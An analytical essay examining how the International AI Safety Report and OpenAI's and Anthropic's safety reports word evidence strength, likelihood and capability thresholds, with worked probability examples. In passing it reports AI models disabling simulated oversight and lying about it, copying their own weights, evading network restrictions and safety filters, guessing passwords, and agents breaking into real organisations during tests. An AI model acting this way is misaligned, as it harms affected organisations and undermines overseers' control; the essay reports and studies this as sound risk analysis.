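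For cyber attacks, the evidence can overstate or understate the risk. A benchmark overstates a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, and understates it if the testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. Even a clear rise in recorded attacks is difficult to interpret, since attackers may be using more AI or defenders may be detecting more attacks. An official who knows about these problems will be less certain about the risk, but still won't know whether to worry more or less.

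Some of the gaps also show what data researchers could collect. Few countries record how much people in each occupation use AI, so most studies of AI and employment instead measure "AI exposure", which is how far AI could affect the tasks in a job. A survey of actual use would help establish whether AI caused the recent fall in employment among younger workers in exposed jobs.

The International AI Safety Report lists evidence gaps for every risk, including those for which it describes the evidence as robust, so the presence of an "Evidence gaps" part doesn't show which risks have the weakest evidence. The report also doesn't rank the gaps by importance, so a missing statistic can appear beside a fundamental doubt about cause and effect.

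### The asterisk

The 2026 report puts an asterisk next to the citation numbers of "industry-affiliated references", a term defined at the head of its reference list. These are papers that a for-profit AI company published, or papers with more than half of their authors affiliated with such a company.

The asterisk can show ties to AI companies that are not clear from the publisher's name. For example, a chart of how people use ChatGPT lists its source as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which is not an AI company, but the asterisk indicates that most of the paper's authors had ties to one.

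The asterisk records affiliation, but not funding or quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, jointly funded a study of whether AI helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons, and the citation has no asterisk. Casper and colleagues cite research reporting that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. A paper by such academics would not have an asterisk unless most of its authors were still affiliated with such a company.

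Asterisks are much more common in some sections than in others. They mark 18 of the 81 works cited on biological and chemical weapons, but only 4 of the 54 on AI-generated content and crime, and 3 of the 82 on human autonomy.

The figure of 18 out of 81 understates how much the assessment of biological weapons depends on companies, because they produced some of the most important results. Anthropic carried out the study that found substantial help from AI, and a chart of AI performance on relevant benchmarks uses only figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies have an obvious reason to play down such a danger, but they may also have a reason to advertise how capable their models are, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

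### Three risks compared

The sections on crime, biological weapons and human autonomy (people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them) rest on very different evidence. If the phrases worked like grades, a word such as "limited" or "mixed" would mean roughly the same in each section.

| Risk | Main kinds of evidence | Phrases used | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content in crime | Reported incidents, journalism, surveys, tests of whether people recognise fakes | "Robust empirical evidence", "strong evidence", "limited" | How often these crimes happen and how much harm they do |
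| Biological weapons | Benchmarks, experiments with harmless substitute tasks, developers' own tests | "Mixed", "substantial uncertainty" | Whether help with individual tasks makes a real weapon more likely |
| Human autonomy | Experiments, a clinical study, surveys, usage data from companies | "Early", "emerging", "mixed", "limited" | Long-term effects, and whether AI causes them |

Criminals clearly use AI-generated content. Executives have transferred millions to fraudsters who used cloned voices or fake video. Experiments help explain why such deception works. In one, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

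The International AI Safety Report states that studies provide "strong evidence of the resulting harms", but that systematic data on how common and severe they are "remains limited". These statements are consistent, since studies can show that a harm occurs without measuring its frequency or severity. The introduction, however, says there is "robust empirical evidence" for the same risk without making this distinction, so someone who reads only the introduction may think researchers know how common and severe the harms are.

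The section on biological weapons gives evidence of what AI systems can do, but describes no actual attack carried out with AI's help. For example, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Making a weapon requires much more than this, and researchers can't test every step because they might break national security laws or international treaties. They often test harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. An "uplift study" compares how well people do a task with and without AI, usually with internet access in both cases.

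The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence as "mixed" because Anthropic's study found that AI without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with proxy tasks, while earlier studies found small effects or none. Most of the earlier results were not statistically significant. Several developers still added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

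The evidence on human autonomy comes from studies of people rather than models. In one, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Some studies of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, found that heavy users were lonelier. Others found that the chatbots reduced loneliness, and one found no measurable effect on social health. Bengio and colleagues call this evidence "mixed" too.

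The word means different things in the two cases. The earlier studies of biological weapons tested less capable models, often on small groups, so all of the results could be correct if AI has since become more helpful. The latest result would then be the best guide, and the sensible next step would be a larger study with current models. The studies of AI companions are harder to reconcile because AI did not simply become better or worse for loneliness between studies. The effect seems to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it, so finding out which users are at risk would be more useful.

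The word "limited" also changes meaning within the International AI Safety Report. For crime, it means that nobody has properly counted a harm that certainly occurs. In the section on autonomy, the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence on chatbots and mental health "limited" because the studies are few, small and short, and it reports no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Researchers still have to establish whether there is an effect to count. An official who read "limited" as a grade of evidence would rate the two risks equally, although the case for acting on crime is much stronger.

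The IPCC's method would reduce this confusion, mainly because it attaches each grade to a particular finding. Using that method, the International AI Safety Report might state that "Criminals use cloned voices for fraud (robust evidence, high agreement)" and that "AI has greatly increased total losses from fraud (limited evidence, low agreement)". Writers could still apply the grades inconsistently, as critics say the IPCC has done, but readers would know which claim each grade applied to.

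## How the International AI Safety Report states likelihood

According to the 2026 executive summary, governments started the International AI Safety Report because a clear understanding of AI risks would let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". However, none of the three editions opens with a scale for likelihood terms, and the 2026 glossary has no entry for "likely", "plausible" or "may". The closest entry is "probabilistic", which the glossary defines as relating to mathematical probability or depending at least partly on chance.

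In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio wrote that scientists were still working towards a consensus on the risks of advanced AI, so in many cases the report "does not put forward confident views". The lack of consensus is a good reason to avoid strong claims, but it doesn't explain why the report has no likelihood scale. A report can give something a 30% chance without expressing a confident view, and British analysts can attach low confidence to any of their likelihood terms.

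### "Likely", "plausible" and "may"

Without definitions, readers have to infer what "likely" means from each sentence. These examples from the 2026 edition show how much the claims differ.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of people likely use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Estimate of a present fact | Better surveys |
| OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5 | Estimate of a company secret | OpenAI publishing the figures |
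| General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Forecast with no date | Nothing, until somebody defines "wide range" and sets a date |
| Risk management measures will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents | Near certainty | A single incident |
| Energy shortages will likely not stop the growth of computing power for AI before the end of the decade | Forecast with a date | Data on the largest training runs up to 2030 |
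| Loss of control would likely require AI systems to operate autonomously for long periods | Judgement about what an event would involve | Perhaps only the event itself |

The claim about risk management is so safe that "likely" badly understates it. Suppose safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to misuse AI, and people made 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%.$$

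On the British yardstick, "likely" would leave at least a one-in-four chance that the measures prevent every incident. That is implausible because criminals already use AI for fraud, so a British analyst would have written "almost certain".

The claim about automation, which Bengio and colleagues call "likely", is also less informative than it looks, because few people dispute it. AI systems already write code and summarise documents, so the forecast partly describes the present. Economists who expect a modest effect on employment and those who expect mass unemployment could both accept it, because automating a task does not necessarily eliminate a job. Bengio and colleagues go on to say that economists disagree about job losses and wages, the part of the subject that matters most to workers, but they give no likelihood for either outcome.

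The word "plausible" in the International AI Safety Report can also mislead readers about likelihood. The executive summary calls it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, so the statement will be correct whatever AI developers achieve. The section on loss of control reports that experts disagree about whether human extinction is "plausible". An official who reads both passages could easily think that a plateau and extinction are about equally probable.

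"May" is the weakest of the three words, and Bengio and colleagues sometimes use it for things that are already happening. They write that AI use "may affect people's ability to make informed choices", although they also cite experiments in which people failed to correct an AI system's mistakes. Elsewhere, they use "may" for a much more speculative claim, that people may still have plenty of job opportunities even if AI advances significantly. They reasonably base this on what happened after earlier waves of automation, but other economists they cite think AI could have a different effect.

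### Forecasts that assume a trend will continue

Many of the report's forecasts begin with "if". One of the most important extends a study of how long a software task AI systems can complete, measured by the time that a skilled person would need. The best systems could complete 30-minute tasks 80% of the time, and this length had doubled about every seven months. After $t$ months, the length would therefore be

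$$L(t) = 30 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{t/7}.$$

This gives an eight-hour working day after 28 months (April 2028) and a 160-hour working month after about 58 months (October 2030), counting from December 2025, when the report's evidence ends.

In the summary of the section on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that, at the current rate, AI systems "will be able to" complete multi-day software tasks by 2030, but in the main text they write that AI systems "could" do this if the trend continues. Both sentences express the same extrapolation, so the change from "will" to "could" doesn't mean anything. The summary also leaves out the 80% success rate, which they describe in the main text as probably too low for many professional uses.

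These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete at the same success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, they would complete tasks that take a working day in May 2027 and a working month in November 2028, almost two years earlier than on the seven-month trend. The forecast in the 2026 International AI Safety Report would still not be wrong, because it applies only "if" the older rate continues.

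The interim edition also makes a conditional forecast that will soon be due. It forecasts that, if recent trends continue, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. If the largest model turns out to have used only 20 times as much, that will show that the trend did not continue, but it won't prove the forecast wrong. To use a conditional forecast, planners also need an estimate of how likely the condition is.

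The 2026 edition gives two very different figures for growth in computing power. According to the summary, the amount used to train the largest models "could grow 125-fold by 2030" without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. According to the main text, these models would use about 3,000 times more by 2030 than they do today if growth continued at five times a year. Both figures seem to come from that same rate, applied over three years in the summary ($5^3 = 125$) and five in the main text ($5^5 = 3{,}125$), but someone who reads only the summary will expect 25 times less growth.

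"Could" here means that growth is technically feasible, not probable. Bengio and colleagues consider chip production "unlikely" to stop the growth before 2030 if investment continues, but they write that nobody knows whether investment will continue. The report therefore gives no estimate of the overall chance that the growth continues, even though it gives a likelihood term for each obstacle.

### The forecasts with numbers

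In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team used new research by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to present more specific forecasts and scenarios. The percentages in the chapter on future capabilities come from these and similar outside studies. Bengio and colleagues quote the percentages without adopting them as their own estimates.

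One set of forecasts comes from FRI's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of experts on AI capabilities, adoption and impact. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would correctly answer 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would correctly answer 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored below 2% in 2024 and about 25% in 2025. The forecast is hard to match with the rest of the report because the report's description of FrontierMath includes Olympiad-level, graduate-level and research-level problems, but no undergraduate-level ones.

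By September 2026, AI had progressed much faster than these experts expected. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated. A model that good would very likely get at least 75% of the easier problems right, so AI has probably passed the level the experts expected for 2030, about four years early. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, after the experts made their forecasts.

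A result above the experts' figure doesn't by itself show that they were wrong, since they expected that to happen half the time. The size of the gap is better evidence, but Bengio and colleagues did not give the range around the forecast, so readers can't tell whether the experts thought a score above 90% in 2026 was possible. FRI itself has since concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

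This is a reason to include numbers. Just before the FrontierMath forecast, Bengio and colleagues write that experts forecast "major progress in reasoning-based problem-solving by 2027-2028". That has turned out to be true, but it would also have been true if models had reached only 55%. Readers could tell from the percentages within months that the experts had been too cautious, and can allow for this when reading the panel's next forecast.

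The same panel's median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. For self-driving vehicles, the report gives no figure, only the panel's expectation that deployment will "still be limited" in 2030, which could describe a service in five cities or in fifty.

The other important forecasts come from METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Forecasters estimated the chance that, at some point in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would then be three times as fast, perhaps because AI systems were doing much of the research. The median estimate was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

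The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long research projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, because the AI experts were already at 20%. The two figures also limit how likely they can have thought those scenarios were. Let $A$ be the threefold acceleration and $C$ be AI doing better than people on month-long projects. Since

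$$P(A) \ge P(A \mid C)\,P(C),$$

a person who gave both figures could have put $P(C)$ at no more than $0.08/0.18 \approx 44\%$. (The figures are medians for a group, so this is only a rough guide to what its members thought.)

The superforecasters also saw other obstacles, since they thought there was about an 82% chance that progress would not triple even if AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues mention possible reasons, such as the ambiguous goals researchers have to deal with and the long time it can take to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

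It is too early to score this forecast. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is nearly double the earlier rate but not triple. The index also differs from the measure in METR's question, so it gives only a rough indication.

None of these forecasts gives the probability of a harm. An official can learn from them that experts saw a one-in-five chance of a dramatic acceleration, but not how much that acceleration would raise the probability of a cyber attack, a biological attack or a loss of control.

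### Four OECD scenarios for 2030

For the longer-term direction of AI, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios that the OECD developed from expert opinion and published evidence.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it happens | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Existing methods reach fundamental limits after 2025 | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
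| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can browse the web and correct errors in longer tasks | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Training runs keep growing, and new algorithms overcome current weaknesses | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
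| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own strategic goals | Researchers make major breakthroughs, and AI increasingly helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The report describes all four scenarios as "plausible" and gives none of them a probability. The OECD chose one historical technology to illustrate each scenario, so the comparisons show that technologies have followed each of these paths, but not how often.

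It is easier to assign probabilities to the OECD's scenarios than to the UK government's five scenarios for 2030, which combine several factors and leave out largely favourable futures. The OECD scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves, from hardly at all to faster than before, and together they cover most possible outcomes. Given clear boundaries between the scenarios, a forecaster could divide 100% among them, for example by giving progress a 10% chance of stalling and a 25% chance of accelerating.

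Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely, which is a good reason not to publish a single figure as the view of all the contributors. But the experts and superforecasters in METR's study also disagreed, and METR's report printed both medians, 20% and 8%. Readers learned more from these figures than they would have from a sentence stating that opinions differed. Such a sentence can also be unclear. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was "possible or likely". Someone could think a slowdown is by far most likely and still think extremely rapid progress is possible, so it is hard to tell how far these experts disagreed.

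The text contains some hints about how likely the scenarios are. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", so most experts presumably think a complete stall has less than a 50% chance. The seven-month trend also reaches month-long software tasks in October 2030, which fits "progress continues" fairly well. However, that scenario covers many kinds of professional work, while the trend is based on software tasks that are tidier than most real projects.

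Events since then count strongly against the OECD's first scenario, in which AI capabilities stay much the same after 2025. The FrontierMath results alone show that capabilities improved a great deal in 2026. Progress could still stall in 2027 or 2028, but at a higher level than the OECD describes. An official who gave the four scenarios equal weight in February 2026, as the word "plausible" might suggest, should now give the first one much less weight.

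### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the interim edition described loss of control as a situation in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm. It reported a "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but said experts disagreed about how plausible such a future was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. They often disagreed because they had different expectations about what society would do to limit the risk, whether those efforts would work and how fast AI would improve.

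In his note on o3 in the January 2025 edition, Bengio listed loss of control among the risks the results were relevant to. He did not say whether the results made loss of control more likely, or by how much.

The 2026 edition defines loss of control more narrowly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The section covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control themselves. The section on human autonomy partly covers the gradual loss of control that comes from relying on AI for too many decisions. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so an expert who gave a lower probability in 2026 than in 2024 might simply have been answering a different question.

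The statement about current systems has become more definite. The 2024 edition reported broad expert agreement on it, while the 2026 executive summary states as fact that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But evidence that emerged between the two editions made the claim somewhat harder to defend. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Another model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights. Models could also increasingly detect whether someone was testing them.

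Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for thinking that this was still far from a loss of control. The behaviour appeared in artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers. AI agents lost track of longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. To escape control, a system would have to combine several capabilities over a long period in the real world.

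Some of these reasons are weaker now. In the data that the 2026 edition used, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time took people about 2.5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the figure at at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In July 2026, AI agents also got past the limits of a test and broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. The break-in was not a loss of control under the 2026 definition, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done, and nobody has reported that regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. The claim that current systems lack the necessary capabilities may therefore still be right, but it needs new evidence because much of the old evidence describes less capable models.

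### What "uncertain likelihood" can mean

The 2026 edition states that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others consider it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. "Sufficiently likely" could mean a 50% chance or a 1% chance. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

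That conclusion could describe at least three different situations. Imagine that officials consult ten experts:

- **Confident disagreement:** Five experts are sure that the chance is about 0.1%, and the other five are sure that it is about 30%.
- **Shared ignorance:** All ten say that the chance might be 15%, but that they wouldn't be surprised to learn that it was 0.1% or 50%.
- **No judgement:** Nobody asks the experts for a figure, or they decline to give one.

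The average estimate is about 15% both when the experts disagree confidently and when none of them knows much, but officials should respond differently in each case. If the experts disagree confidently, at least half of them are badly wrong, so officials should find out which assumptions divide them and test those. If nobody knows much, officials need basic research and good monitoring, and should expect new results to change everyone's estimate. If nobody has made a judgement, the easiest next step is to ask for one, as surveys of AI researchers have done for other catastrophic outcomes.

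The 2026 edition contains some evidence for each reading. Some of the sceptics it cites argue that AI systems will "never" develop the necessary capabilities, which is a confident opinion. The section on evidence gaps describes something closer to shared ignorance, with few detailed models of how a loss of control would happen and no reliable way to determine whether today's behaviour would become dangerous in more capable systems. That section contains no probability estimates, although the chapter on capabilities quotes forecasters.

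Most likely, all three apply, and the word "uncertain" combines them. Bengio and colleagues infer from the disagreement among experts that the likelihood is uncertain. This is reasonable for a reader who can't tell which experts are right, but it hides that many of the experts may not feel uncertain at all.

Strong disagreement is not surprising, because a loss of control depends on several things. The 2026 edition lists three factors: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. If all three are necessary, the chance of a loss of control can't be higher than

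$$P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{opportunity} \mid \text{both}).$$

Someone who puts these at 50%, 20% and 50% gets an upper limit of 5%, while someone who puts them at 10%, 5% and 20% gets 0.1%. These illustrative estimates differ by a factor of at most five at any step, but the results differ by a factor of 50. Publishing a range for each factor would show officials which factors experts disagree about, even if the experts never agreed on the overall figure.

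Loss of control would clearly fail the IPCC's test of high confidence, which is a good argument for not giving its likelihood. But under the IPCC's rules, the 2026 edition might still have rated the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, and readers would have known that the missing likelihood was deliberate.

Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in the report "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". Readers need this warning because the number of pages given to each risk could easily mislead them. Loss of control gets eight pages, the most of the eight risk sections, while AI-generated content and crime, which is already harming people, gets five.

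Without a stated likelihood, the report is harder for governments to use when they decide on rules. According to the 2026 edition, it is difficult to assess when AI models would be "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation". That threshold is partly a political choice, since it depends on how much risk people will accept and what the safeguards cost. But even a government that had set its limit at a 1% chance could not tell from the report whether experts think AI has reached it.

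## Risk words in developers' and evaluators' reports

AI developers have to choose safeguards for each new model before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it is. OpenAI and Anthropic use capability thresholds for this, which describe the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The companies often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have developed their own phrases for saying so.

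### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in December 2023, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cyber security, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how much hacking people can do. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

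In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold, but expected models to cross it "in the near future". Less than three months later, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI announced that it would treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first model it had treated this way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but wrote that it could not rule this out.

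That conclusion came from three tests. OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It tests these skills with hacking puzzles for professionals, attacks on a simulated network, and a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications. All three tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. For example, the puzzles have prepared solutions, and nobody defends the simulated network. OpenAI therefore considers excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them rules out that rating.

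GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. On the web vulnerability challenges OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model succeeded 90% of the time and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The change from "not High" to "cannot rule out High" doesn't mean the danger suddenly increased.

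The phrase gives no probability because the tests don't provide one. Suppose that the chance of a model being High was $p$ before testing, that a High model always passes, and that a model below High passes with probability $f$. After a pass, the chance that the model is High is

$$P(\text{High} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 2% and $f$ is 50%, the result is about 4%. If $p$ is 20% and $f$ is 10%, it is about 71%. OpenAI could truthfully write "cannot rule out" in both cases. Still, OpenAI's statement depends on tests that earlier models had failed, which makes it more informative than the one in the UK government's 2023 paper on future risks, where GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential risk.

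A company can act on such a statement because it doesn't always need a precise probability. If a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, effective safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. For a model that has passed every test, the chance is probably higher than that, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex also had fairly small drawbacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It expected this rerouting to affect very few requests.

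OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex said that the company lacked definitive evidence for the model's "high" cybersecurity rating, but people soon left out this caveat when they repeated the rating. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

### OpenAI's rating of Astra

A model is Critical in cyber security if it can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI changed its description of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, twice in less than four weeks.

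| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | "May meet" Critical, on preliminary evidence | Described its work on monitoring, alignment and containment |
| 1 September | "We now believe" it meets Critical | Prepared for release, with its most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a group of testers |

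OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first of these judgements, which the company had reached the day before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for risky actions, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. These measures were much more burdensome than the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the probability behind "cannot rule out" mattered more. A company might reasonably accept monitoring, but not a long delay, for a 2% chance.

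The wording in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, could be a stronger claim than "cannot rule out" or the same claim in different words. Both phrases fit any probability above zero and below one, so readers could not tell whether the evidence had become stronger in the 11 days between the two statements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. Astra had now done the kind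 of thing the threshold describes, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had only passed tests that a High model would also pass.

Critical, like High, depends on words with no exact limits, so OpenAI still had to make a judgement. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes successes against only a few. The announcement also summarises the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet than the definition's "without human intervention". These differences don't make the rating wrong, and the case for caution was already strong.

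The rating also describes what Astra can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. This claim matters most to the public, but it includes no probability or definition of "sufficiently". As support, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to get round its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past further layers of monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how often someone would get past all of them.

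In another test, modelled on the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. "Never" is more reassuring the more times the test was run. If there were 100 runs, a model that tried such attacks 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never trying one.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic rates overall risk as well as capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, requires the company to test models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the results. The ratings below come from its reports on successive models in 2026.

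| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating | Risk that the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Low | Catastrophic risks from deployment, including chemical and biological weapons |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models | Alignment risk |
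| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions substantially enable significant harm |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low | Catastrophic harm from alignment risks |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |

The apparent fall in risk between May and June comes from a difference in what the ratings cover. Anthropic (2026) gave Opus 4.8 one rating for several catastrophic risks together, which is naturally higher than a rating for misalignment alone. Anthropic's February rating was narrower, since it left out cases in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central part. The wording of the ratings also suggests that the risk rose in September.

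Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both still rate the risk as "very low", while stating that it is higher than before. It is good that Anthropic mentions the increase, because the rating alone would not show it. But Anthropic's explanation of the Opus 5 rating gives neither a percentage for "very low" nor a period over which the risk is assessed. If the term meant anything under 1%, the risk could have grown from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing the rating.

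Anthropic rated Opus 5 as very low risk mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, which it had already given that rating. The company found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall, had no more worrying tendencies, and was no better at acting covertly in ways that would reduce the company's confidence. The rating for Fable 5 built on an earlier one for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work for every release, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to every later model.

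Anthropic also had direct evidence from its internal use of Opus 5. The model occasionally tried to get round network restrictions or safety filters, and an early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. These cases and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. Anthropic did not consider them a significant risk because the model was trying to complete its task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A rate just below 0.01% would still produce almost 1,000 incidents in ten million responses, so the rating depends much more on how serious the incidents could become than on how rare they are.

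The rating rose from "very low" to "low" on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber security evaluations. These disclosures probably include Anthropic's own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Opus 5 card, which gave the "very low" rating, had come out only six days earlier. Some of the behaviour that later led Anthropic to change the rating had already happened by then, whether or not Anthropic knew about it.

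Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose Anthropic had been sure that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, and then came to think that there was a one-in-ten chance that the true figure was 5%. Its overall estimate would become

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%,$$

almost six times as high, even though 0.1% would still be the most likely figure. A British intelligence analyst could report the likelihood and the lower confidence separately. Anthropic's single word combines them, so readers of the September rating can't tell how much of the change comes from each. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the "low" rating and referred readers to the company's August risk report for the reasons.

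### The argument in the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, several with a likelihood term. This is much clearer than a single rating, because a critic can attack a particular step. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four other claims support this one, but each justifies only a weaker term by itself. They draw on experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour ("somewhat unlikely"), the way Anthropic trained the current models ("somewhat unlikely"), and its tests of them ("unlikely").

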